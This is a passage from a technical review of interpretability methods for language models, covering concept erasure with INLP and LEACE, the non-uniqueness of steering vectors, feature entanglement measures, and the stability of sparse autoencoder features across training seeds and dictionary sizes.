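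The number of rounds depends heavily on the classifier. The one in these experiments maximizes the gap between the classes, so words near the boundary determine its direction. The class averages can still differ after that direction is deleted, and the next classifier uses the remaining difference. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) instead deleted the direction joining the two class averages. One such deletion did what took INLP 10 to 15 rounds. When they then added random deletions, the embeddings changed overall in the same ways as under INLP. Many of INLP's rounds are therefore poor evidence of further gender directions.

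### The rank that LEACE removes

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one deletion can be enough. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. For k classes, the covariances between activations and labels form a matrix with one column per class:

column j = P(class j) × (average of class j − overall average)

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removes the space that these columns span while changing the activations as little as possible. The columns add up to zero because the overall average is the weighted average of the class averages, so at most k − 1 of them are independent. For a yes-or-no concept, LEACE therefore removes at most one direction.

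Suppose one model stores sentiment in a single coordinate, and another copies it into 50 coordinates with separate noise in each. In both models, the difference between the average positive and average negative activation is a single vector. LEACE therefore removes one direction from each, even though the second model stores sentiment in 50 coordinates.

Experiments on the language model BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags show the same dependence on labels. LEACE reduced the rank of the activations by 17, one less than the number of tags. INLP reduced it by 360 (20 rounds times 18 classes), and a classifier could still predict the tags better than chance afterwards. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) reports the same pattern for document embeddings, where K clusters gave a rank of K − 1 and 32 continuous SAE features gave a rank of 32.

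A rank below the limit could be informative. For example, if the averages for negative, neutral and positive texts lay on one line, the rank would be 1 instead of 2. But averages from a finite sample rarely line up exactly, and even randomly shuffled labels will usually give the maximum rank. So a researcher would have to compare the sizes of the columns' independent components with those from shuffled labels.

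The limit also leaves out information that isn't in the class averages. If one class has activations at −1 and 1 and another at −3 and 3, their averages are equal but their spreads differ. *MANCE* (2026) notes that a nonlinear probe can use such differences to recover a binary concept after LEACE, and it deletes two more directions to remove those differences.

A low-rank concept can still matter a lot to the model. In the LEACE paper, erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA-7B raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting random directions of the same rank left it at 0.69. The erasure method can also change which layer appears to matter most. In BERT, the damage peaked at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. INLP removes so many dimensions that its peak may have little to do with parts of speech.

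### Why steering vectors may not be unique

Researchers can also test a direction by adding it to a model's activations. A steering vector v is commonly the average activation on texts that show a trait, such as politeness, minus the average on texts that don't. The researcher adds αv to the activation h at one layer, where α sets the strength. If the output becomes more polite, then adding v affects politeness, but other directions may have the same effect.

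Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this conclusion doesn't follow. A model gives each possible next token a score called a logit. For a small intervention, the logits change approximately linearly:

logits(h + αv) ≈ logits(h) + αJv

The matrix J, called the Jacobian, holds the rate at which each logit changes with each number in the activation. Its null space contains every vector n for which Jn = 0. For any such n,

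J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

so v and v + n have the same effect on the output, as do v + 2n, v + 3n and so on. With d numbers in an activation, the null space has d − rank(J) dimensions. In the terms of the earlier example with a + b = 5, the output identifies Jv but not v.

The algebra is sound, but it applies only if J has a null space. J has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the activation. Since there are many more rows than columns, its rank could be d, the number of columns, which would leave no null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath cite evidence that the effective rank, which ignores weak directions, is usually much lower. Weak directions still have a small effect, so this evidence supports only approximate equivalence. J also differs between prompts. For two vectors to be equivalent on every prompt, their difference must lie in the null space of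 every Jacobian, and the intersection of these null spaces may be much smaller than any single one.

### Whether covariance reveals the null space

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from activations on 200 prompts. They took the covariance matrix of the activations and applied singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into independent directions and gives the strength of each as a singular value. They counted the singular values above 0.01 at three layers of each model.

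| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per activation (d) | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Effective rank | 57, 59, 63 | 139, 127, 116 |
| Reported null-space share | 93.7–94.3% | 86.1–88.4% |
| Share from (d − rank)/d | 98.5–98.6% | 93.2–94.3% |

The reported shares don't match the paper's formula, but they do match a calculation that divides each rank by 1,000 instead of d. Also, if each prompt supplies one activation, 200 prompts give a covariance matrix with a rank of at most 199. At least 95% of Llama's dimensions and 90% of Qwen's would then count as null, whatever the models were like.

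The main problem, which a larger sample would not fix, is that the covariance shows where activations vary, while the Jacobian shows what affects the output. If activations vary only in the first of two coordinates and the model's output depends only on the second, then the second coordinate spans the covariance's null space even though it is the only one that can change the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the two null spaces coincide.

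A direct check is to push an activation along a direction and see whether the logits move. Billa (2026) does this in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* with ten random directions at each layer, moving the activation by 1% of its length each time. Venkatesh and Kurapath provide a similar check by adding to v an orthogonal vector of the same length. The table shows the Euclidean distance the logits moved.

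| Trait | Qwen: adding v | Qwen: adding the orthogonal vector to v | Llama: adding v | Llama: adding the orthogonal vector to v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 44 | 41 | 119 | 64 |
| Sentiment | 68 | 63 | 88 | 62 |
| Truthfulness | 113 | 118 | 206 | 121 |
| Politeness | 53 | 53 | 117 | 99 |
| Agreeableness | 76 | 65 | 120 | 85 |

A vector in the null space would leave the logits roughly unchanged. In Qwen, the orthogonal vectors moved the logits about as much as v did, so these vectors were not in the null space.

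Venkatesh and Kurapath read the same data as evidence of equivalence. They divide the effect of adding the orthogonal vector by the distance between the logits under v and under a separate random vector of the same length. The ratio is below one in every case. But a model that responded equally to all directions would also have a ratio below one, about 0.71 (1/√2). This is because random-looking vectors with many components are nearly at right angles, so swapping v for a random vector changes the activation by about √2 times the length of v. Qwen's ratios run from 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's are lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, which is consistent with v moving Llama's logits more than an orthogonal vector does.

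### Random directions are usually harmless

The main experiment measured the traits of generated text instead of logits. For each of the five traits, Venkatesh and Kurapath computed v from 50 contrast pairs and steered at the middle layer of each model. They added random unit vectors orthogonal to v and used pre-trained classifiers to score the output on 100 new prompts. They compared the scores with and without the added vector using Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

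With ten random vectors per trait, Cohen's d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. A larger test with 50 vectors per trait gave averages from 0.08 to 0.29, with values above 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. In a test with varied prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts like those used to compute v. The paper attributes this to the higher variance of the classifiers' scores, but d already divides by the standard deviation, so higher variance alone wouldn't raise it.

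We would expect these small differences even if politeness had exactly one direction. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 1/64. Adding a random vector therefore barely changes the activation along the politeness direction. The added vectors also have length one, while v has the length of the average difference, so they may be small compared with v.

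The experiment does support a modest form of non-uniqueness. A politeness score is a single measurement, so it cannot determine the 4,096 numbers in a steering vector. Many vectors may make a model polite even if they all work through the same direction. A researcher might still be able to identify that direction by steering along many different vectors and working out which part of each one changes the score.

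Vectors from different extraction methods are a better test, because researchers might use them in practice. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared v with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, and Cohen's d between their effects was at most 0.25 in absolute value. This result is also ambiguous, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and reversing the vector should reverse its effect in the linear approximation. Unless something else fixes the sign, the component and its reverse could both match v's effect only if the effects were small.

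*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence. The researchers made steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-chat, using seven prompt formats that differed in whether they included instructions, examples or the answer itself. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no format clearly worked better than the others. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's longer account of this work, the effects of many formats correlated above 0.8 across behaviours. Correlations across individual prompts were much more mixed, and some were negative. Vectors that look equivalent on average can therefore act differently on a particular input, so finer measurements can shrink the equivalence class.

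### Measuring entanglement with DCI-ES

Even a steering vector that isn't unique might change only the intended trait. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee et al., 2025) tested whether SAE features do this, starting with four scores from the DCI-ES framework.

| Score | What it measures | What a low value exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement | Whether each feature predicts only one concept | A feature that mixes concepts |
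| Completeness | Whether a single feature accounts for each concept | A concept split across many features |
| Informativeness | How well a probe predicts the concept from all the features | A concept missing from the features |
| Explicitness | How well simple probes can predict the concept | A concept that is present but hard to extract |

To compute the first two scores, a researcher trains classifiers to predict the concepts and records the importance Rᵢⱼ of feature i for concept j. The disentanglement of feature i is

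Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ log Rᵢⱼ

For the score to range from 0 to 1, the importances in the sum must add up to 1 and the base of the logarithm must be the number of concepts. With four concepts, a feature scores 1 if it predicts only one of them, 0.5 if it predicts two equally well, and 0 if it predicts all four equally well. Completeness uses the same formula but sums over features for a given concept.

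Mueller and colleagues generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. All the SAEs had high disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but low completeness. A probe's accuracy generally stopped improving once it used about ten features. Most features thus seemed to belong to only one concept, though each concept had several features.

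Based on these scores, the researchers expected that steering a feature would not change other concepts. They raised the feature most correlated with each concept to five times its maximum activation, then used probes at the final layer to see which concepts had changed. Selectivity is the size of the intended effect divided by the total size of the effects on other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across SAE types, models and training conditions. At 0.25, the unintended effects add up to four times the intended one. If they were spread evenly over the seven to nine other concept values in this dataset, each unintended effect would be about half as large as the intended one.

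The features also did not interfere with each other, although each influenced several concepts. Steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output. High disentanglement concerns detection, so it can make control seem better than it is.

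The four scores require labelled concepts, so they are partly a form of external validation. They also can't expose entanglement with a concept that nobody labelled. For example, a feature that mixed sentiment with sarcasm could still have a disentanglement score of 1 in this dataset, because sarcasm isn't labelled. The interaction check could be run on a model's logits without labels, but it also gave the most reassuring result of the checks.

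### Concepts that occur together

Two concept directions can be similar because the concepts often appear together in the training examples. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) gives an example from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the directions for "beard" and "necktie" are similar because both often appear in pictures of men. The cosine between two directions is a useful warning that requires no further labels, but it does not show whether the overlap comes from the photographs or from how the network represents the two concepts.

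The proposed remedy is a penalty that pushes the directions towards right angles with one another. Steering with the resulting directions inserted and removed concepts with less effect on correlated ones. This result is evidence that the penalty helped, but the angles are not, because the penalty was designed to produce them. When concepts always occur together, even this kind of remedy needs an assumption about how to separate them. Mueller and colleagues found that the quality of probes began to fall once the correlation between concepts in the training data exceeded about 0.5.

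Correlations in the data used to examine a model can also mislead. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a microscope artefact, so the classifier could not have learned to rely on the artefact. They then examined it with images in which the artefact's correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. A linear probe's importance score for the artefact rose to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts. The score from ICON, their alternative method, stayed below 1% in the last two layers. In classifiers that had learned to use the artefact, ICON's score rose to 43%.

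ICON divides the variance of a layer's activations among a set of labelled concepts and the outcome that the network predicts. When several concepts could account for the same variance, ICON assigns it to the strongest contributor. This rule prevents many false alarms, but it is an assumption used to choose among divisions that fit the data equally well. If a model used two correlated concepts, ICON might assign too little variance to the weaker one. In simulations with known answers, ICON's error at the last internal layer was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative.

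As an internal diagnostic, ICON also reports the share of variance that none of the labelled concepts explains. A large share can mean that the labels omit an important concept or that the network encodes a labelled concept nonlinearly. Even a small share doesn't show how to divide the explained variance among correlated concepts.

### Predicting when steering will be unreliable

Steering often fails on individual inputs even when it works on average. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, steering made the desired answer less likely for about a third of the prompts, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Poor agreement between the steering vector and the individual pair differences is one warning sign. For the behaviours that were hardest to steer, some differences were at right angles to the vector.

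The lengths of the differences are another sign of the same problem. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so their average is shorter than they are. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences had the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector would be about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least.

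However, closer agreement among the differences does not always mean better steering. Adding instructions to the training prompts made the differences agree much more closely, and ten pairs were often enough for a stable vector, but those vectors steered no better than the others. An instruction that appears in every positive prompt may simply add the same shift to every difference. Agreement can therefore help compare behaviours under one prompt format, but not choose between formats.

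Braun and colleagues also measured how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector, using the discriminability index:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(variance₊ + variance₋))

A higher d′ predicted larger effects and fewer failures, but d′ depends on the direction along which it is measured. In Braun's longer account, positive and negative activations for a hard-to-steer behaviour overlapped along the steering vector but were fully separate along a direction from linear discriminant analysis. This full separation does not show that the model has a clean direction for the behaviour, because the analysis used the same 1,000 activations to find the direction and to measure separation, and 1,000 points in general position in 4,096 dimensions can always be separated perfectly, even with random labels.

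In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested d′ as a way to choose the layer for steering in three newer models. On multiple-choice questions about five behaviours, trying only the three layers with the highest d′ recovered a median of 97% of the best possible improvement. For longer answers, the median was 90% to 100%, depending on how they computed the steering vector. An activation's position along the steering direction also predicted whether steering succeeded on that input for multiple-choice datasets with a high d′, but the results were inconsistent for longer answers.

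Billa predicts steering success from how often the model's own output layer, applied to an intermediate activation, already gives the correct next token. This accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with steering success across 24 pairs of concepts tested with similar prompts. Across a mixed set of tasks, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. Billa also trained a small neural network to correct the intermediate activation first. For questions about geography, the right answer then appeared every time, compared with 28% without the correction. Steering with an average difference can therefore fail when the information is present but in a form that the output layer can't yet use.

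For individual SAE features, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that the main predictor of steerability was how closely other features crowd around the feature's direction. How often features are active together did not usefully predict steerability, but 59 of the 75 features were never active in the 99 prompts used to measure this, so their scores were necessarily zero.

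## Whether sparse autoencoders find the same features when retrained

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from random values, so a feature may depend on those values as well as on the model being studied. Researchers test for this by retraining the SAE from different starting values and counting the features that reappear. The share ranges from less than a third to more than 90%, depending largely on the size and type of SAE. A feature that reappears is unlikely to be an accident of the starting values, but it may still be a product of the training method.

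### The seed test

For an activation x, an SAE computes feature strengths f and a reconstruction x̂:

f = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Uf + c

Each row of the encoder matrix W determines when a feature is active, and the matching column of the decoder matrix U is the feature's direction. The SAE also learns the constants b and c. In a ReLU SAE, σ is the ReLU function, and training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. In a TopK SAE, σ keeps only the k largest strengths for each token, so no penalty is necessary.

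A sparse autoencoder's loss has many local minima, and training from different starting points can lead to different ones. To compare two dictionaries, researchers pair up features whose directions have a high cosine similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. A simpler rule, which needs less computation, matches each feature to its nearest counterpart, even if several features share it. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, the two rules gave nearly identical sets of matched features.

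Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted a feature as shared only if its encoder row and decoder column both matched the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

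Features without a counterpart often have a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where the feature was active. The feature paired with it in the second SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to characters embedded in longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might have concluded that the model had no feature for these citations.

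### How often each feature reappears

A comparison of two SAEs gives each feature a yes or a no. With many SAEs, Gerasimov and colleagues could estimate a probability instead. They chose one SAE as the anchor and counted how many of the other N contained a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7 to the anchor's feature i. If that count is Xᵢ, the estimated reappearance probability is

p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / N

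If the runs are independent, Xᵢ follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of p̂ᵢ is √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N). With 96 SAEs, N is 95 and the standard error is at most about 0.05. The researchers call a feature stable if p̂ᵢ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

The main experiment used TopK SAEs with 16,384 features and k = 64, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75, but this average combines many features close to 1 with a smaller group close to 0. Longer training reduced the unstable group, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable group collapsed.

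Unstable features tend to respond to spelling, such as the letters "Tro" at the start of a word, while stable features include ones that respond to reflexive pronouns or phrases that express purpose. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of the descriptions of stable ones. The word "phrase" occurred in 4% and 32%, respectively. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 distinguished stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy on a balanced test of 100 features.

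Unstable features also contribute less to the reconstruction. On average they are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features. To compensate, the researchers removed four random unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still changed the reconstruction only slightly, whereas removing the stable ones damaged it substantially. GPT-2's next-token predictions showed the same pattern when it ran on the altered reconstructions. However, these results are averages over ordinary text, where a feature that matters only in rare situations would have almost no effect on the average, so they don't show that any particular unstable feature is unimportant.

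### Why ReLU and TopK results disagree

Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2. Their results appear below with the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| SAE type | Active features per token | FVE | Unstable | Stable |
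|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The ReLU SAE is the most stable but reconstructs the activations least accurately, so choosing an SAE by stability alone would favour one that leaves out more of what the model represents.

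In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report the opposite ranking. They measured the average cosine similarity between matched features on Pythia-160M and found that TopK designs scored highest, at about 0.80. They argue that earlier pessimism about SAEs was excessive because features can be highly consistent with suitable design and training choices.

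The measures differ, which may explain part of the conflict. An average cosine of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of features reappeared, and about 17% of the matched pairs in one comparison had a cosine below 0.58. Song and colleagues also tuned each design for the highest agreement between seeds. Their ReLU SAE had many rarely active features, which lowered its average. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) mention a similar suggestion, that the studies had different numbers of "dead" features, which are never active, but they leave the question open.

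### Different features in the same plane

The reappearance rate can also be low when training recovers the same structure with every seed. Suppose part of an activation varies equally in all directions of a plane. Three features spaced 120° apart can reconstruct any point in the plane, with at most two active at once. Rotating all three together works equally well, so runs with different seeds may produce different rotations.

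The angle between a feature in the first SAE and the nearest feature in the second is uniformly distributed between 0° and 60°. With a cosine cut-off of 0.7, which corresponds to 45.6°, the feature reappears with probability 45.6/60 = 0.76. With a cut-off of 0.9, which corresponds to 25.8°, the probability falls to 0.43. Both SAEs recover the plane exactly, regardless of the cut-off.

The 0.76 is close to the average for GPT-2, but every feature in the plane has the same probability of reappearing, while most features in GPT-2 reappear nearly always or nearly never. A report of seed stability should therefore include the distribution as well as the mean.

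Gerasimov and colleagues looked for shared regions of this kind among the unstable GPT-2 features. They computed the effective rank, which measures how many directions a set of vectors spreads over. For equal numbers of features, the effective rank was 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for the unstable features and 80–81% for the stable ones. The unstable features thus occupy a smaller region, though it still has 450 to 500 effective dimensions.

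A region that large would overlap with almost any other by chance, since a random 500-dimensional subspace already captures about 65% of the squared length of an arbitrary vector. In a more demanding test, the researchers took only the strongest few directions from one seed's unstable features, then progressively more, and measured how much of another seed's unstable features they captured. These directions captured nearly as much of the other seed's unstable features as of their own seed's.

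In the artificial data mentioned earlier, a shared region was enough to produce instability. Of the 100 known features, 20 lay in a single plane of a 32-dimensional space. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features for the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. This is lower than in the example above, so the SAEs did not cover the plane with evenly spaced features. Different SAEs' subspaces for these features were still more alike than random ones. The researchers caution that other mechanisms may cause some of the instability in real models.

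### Predicting stability from a single run

Training dozens of SAEs is expensive. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict from one TopK SAE which of its features would reappear in others. They used six statistics for each feature:

- how often it is active;
- its average strength when active;
- how much the reconstruction worsens without it;
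- the length of its encoder row;
- its encoder constant;
- neighbour crowding, the average cosine between its direction and the ten nearest directions in the same SAE.

On Pythia-70M with k = 64, a classifier using all six predictors had an AUROC of 0.869, meaning it would rank a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time. Activation frequency alone gave 0.610, and neighbour crowding alone gave 0.816. Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded regions tended to be more stable than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region should leave features more freedom to rotate.

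Crowding could have produced this result artificially, since a feature in a dense region has many potential matches. Two checks count against this. When the researchers randomly rotated the second dictionary, which preserves its density but removes any real correspondence, crowding had no predictive power. Stable features and their counterparts were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the next-best matches had correlations of 0.03 or less. The second check covered only features that reappeared, so the others could still be rotations within a shared region.

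On larger Pythia models, the classifier worked almost as well as classifiers trained on those models' own labels. On GPT-2, its AUROC was 0.414, which is worse than guessing, but rose to 0.772 when the researchers rescaled the statistics for that model. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers left out features that reappeared in some but not all of the other runs.

With k = 256, only 3.4% of features were stable. About 69% were dead, but among the live ones about 16% were stable. The classifier still had an AUROC of 0.708. A ranking shows which features are the best candidates, but it can look useful even when hardly any of them would reappear after retraining. Anyone using this shortcut would still need a few extra runs to find out how many features are stable.

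### What counts as an independent run

A seed test measures stability only to the extent that the runs differ. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposed reducing instability by requiring every feature direction to be a weighted average of real activations. Brzozowski and Chung found that the reported stability came largely from the starting point. The method clusters the activations and uses the cluster centres as the initial feature directions, so every run begins with the same dictionary.

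The table compares this method with ordinary TopK SAEs initialised either randomly or from the same cluster centres. It gives the average of one minus the cosine similarity between matched features, so lower values mean closer agreement. DINOv2 is an image model.

| SAE | Starting directions | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | Random | 0.200 | 0.433 |
| Archetypal | Shared cluster centres | 0.170 | 0.243 |
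| Ordinary TopK | Shared cluster centres | 0.112 | 0.068 |

With the shared start, the ordinary SAE became the most stable of the three. Brzozowski and Chung separately gave the archetypal SAEs random starts and measured the distance between two runs during training. After 50 million tokens the distance was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary SAEs. They distinguish stability (runs agree at the end) from stabilisation (runs with different starts move closer together). Only stabilisation is evidence that the data determine the features. The experiments covered one layer of Pythia and one class of images, so the archetypal constraint might help elsewhere.

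Cosine similarity can also exaggerate agreement. If all activations lie far from zero in roughly the same direction, vectors near them will point in similar directions even if they differ in other ways. Subtracting the mean activation reduced the average cosine similarity between Pythia's cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002.

According to Paulo and Belrose, the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, used the same random seed for every SAE. Features at neighbouring layers may therefore be similar partly because of the shared seed. The main studies of seed stability also use the same order of training data in every run. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes the SAEs easier to match, and that it remains unknown whether SAEs would learn the same features if the order changed.

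### Conditions for identifiability

Some claims need more than the same directions reappearing, because two SAEs may have the same dictionary but activate different features on the same input. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) therefore requires both the dictionary and the feature strengths to agree, apart from the features' order and signs. It proves that agreement on the dictionary doesn't guarantee agreement on the feature strengths.

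The proof uses a dictionary with two ways to describe the same plane. Suppose it contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The point (3, 3) is three times the first plus three times the second. It is also twice the third plus twice the fourth. Both descriptions are exact and use two features, so neither the reconstruction error nor the sparsity favours one of them. (SAEs scale directions to length one, which would change only the strengths.)

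A second theorem gives conditions under which the dictionary and strengths are nearly identifiable:

- The reconstruction error is low on almost every input.
- The features active on any two inputs are distinct enough that combining them roughly preserves length.
- No two features always occur together, and each feature is sometimes the only one that two inputs have in common.
- The strengths of the active features vary enough.

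The second condition excludes the dictionary above, because its features add up to zero when combined with strengths of 3, 3, −2 and −2. This condition is a weaker form of the restricted isometry property from signal processing, which covers all combinations of features and is impractical to check. Nelson and colleagues check only combinations that occur in the data, so their guarantee applies only to data of the same kind. When they later formalised the proofs in the proof checker Lean, they found that their original last condition was too weak and strengthened it.

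They tested three remedies, adding them one at a time. The first allows negative feature strengths, so that an SAE doesn't need separate features for opposite directions. The second penalises dictionaries that violate the length condition. The third gives the encoder five steps instead of one to choose the active features. The table shows the average cosine between matched directions, followed by the overlap between the sets of active features. An overlap of 1 means both SAEs activate the same features.

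| SAE | Artificial data: cosine | Artificial data: overlap | Pythia-160M: cosine | Pythia-160M: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative strengths | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With length penalty added | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With five-step encoder added | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On artificial data, the three remedies together almost eliminate the differences between runs. On Pythia, the same combination has the lowest reconstruction error but is slightly less stable than an ordinary TopK SAE. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the optimiser is responsible. The ordinary SAE's directions have an average cosine of 0.81 between runs, but the overlap between its active sets is only 0.40. A seed test that compares only directions would miss this low overlap, which matters to anyone who uses features to explain individual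 outputs.

Song and colleagues give a guarantee for TopK SAEs with perfect reconstruction, which relies on a specially chosen set of k × C(m, k)² examples, where m is the number of features and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For 16 features with three active at a time, that is 940,800 examples. In their experiment with those settings, TopK SAEs came close to the true features with only 50,000 examples, so the guarantee requires more examples than necessary. The guarantee still gives little assurance about dictionaries with thousands of features.

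In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung propose another remedy, which is to constrain each encoder row so that its dot product with the feature's own direction is exactly one. They report better reconstruction, fewer dead features and greater stability across seeds.

### Stable but wrong, unstable but useful

If the training objective favours the wrong features, SAEs trained with different seeds may all learn them. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data in which about 11 correlated features were active at a time. An SAE that also used 11 features at a time learned the true features exactly, but one limited to five mixed correlated features, and the error affected every feature in its dictionary. The sparsity setting causes this error, so retraining with another seed should not remove it.

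Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stability of TopK rose as k fell, so choosing k by stability would favour small values, where this kind of mixing occurs. Nobody knows the right k for GPT-2, so the most stable setting in the table could be better or worse than the others. Song and colleagues report that both very small and very large k reduce agreement in their artificial data. If the same were true of real models, stability would be a better guide to k, but the studies of real models described above found only the decline at larger k.

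*Feature Hedging* (2025) describes another shared bias. In one artificial dataset, a second feature is active 20% of the time when the first is active and 10% of the time otherwise. An SAE too narrow to represent both can mix part of the second into its direction for the first. A wide enough SAE separates them. Retraining the narrow SAE would probably reproduce the mixture, and the high reappearance probability would then count as evidence for a direction that mixes two features.

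SAEs from different training runs can also disagree with each other even when they match the true features well. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on data with only 80 true ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 between the SAEs' features and the true ones, but 0.77 between SAEs from different runs. Because the SAEs had more features than the data, each run could represent the same true feature in several acceptable ways.

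In real data, stability also depends on how common a concept is. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, the average cosine similarity between matched features was 0.96 for the most frequently active features and 0.51 for the rarest. A safety researcher may be looking for rare concepts, so discarding unstable features could remove the most relevant ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of both groups by pooling features from several SAEs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features that reappeared most often and briefly trained a new SAE from them. The new SAE rebuilt the activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE and was more stable. But during this training, some of the chosen features moved towards directions that reappeared less often, which suggests those directions help with reconstruction.

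A match between two features' directions doesn't show that the features do the same thing in the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests this by comparing how the output changes when each feature in a matched pair is removed. In DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper recommends reporting this share beside the number of pairs with high cosine similarity.

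### How features change with dictionary size

Even if SAEs trained with different seeds learned identical features, SAEs with a different dictionary size could learn different ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-2 SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features to find out whether any size gives a complete list of features that cannot be broken down further.

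To test completeness, they inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", while the nearest features in the 768-feature SAE had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. Other features made the reconstruction worse because they repeated information the smaller SAE already captured, and these worked only as replacements for similar features in it.

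Larger dictionaries also combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two. An SAE with nine features can have one for every combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-feature solution even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

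To test whether real features were combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature SAE. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these parts left out much of each feature. A successful split also doesn't show that the parts are more fundamental, because the meta-SAE is itself trained to favor sparsity.

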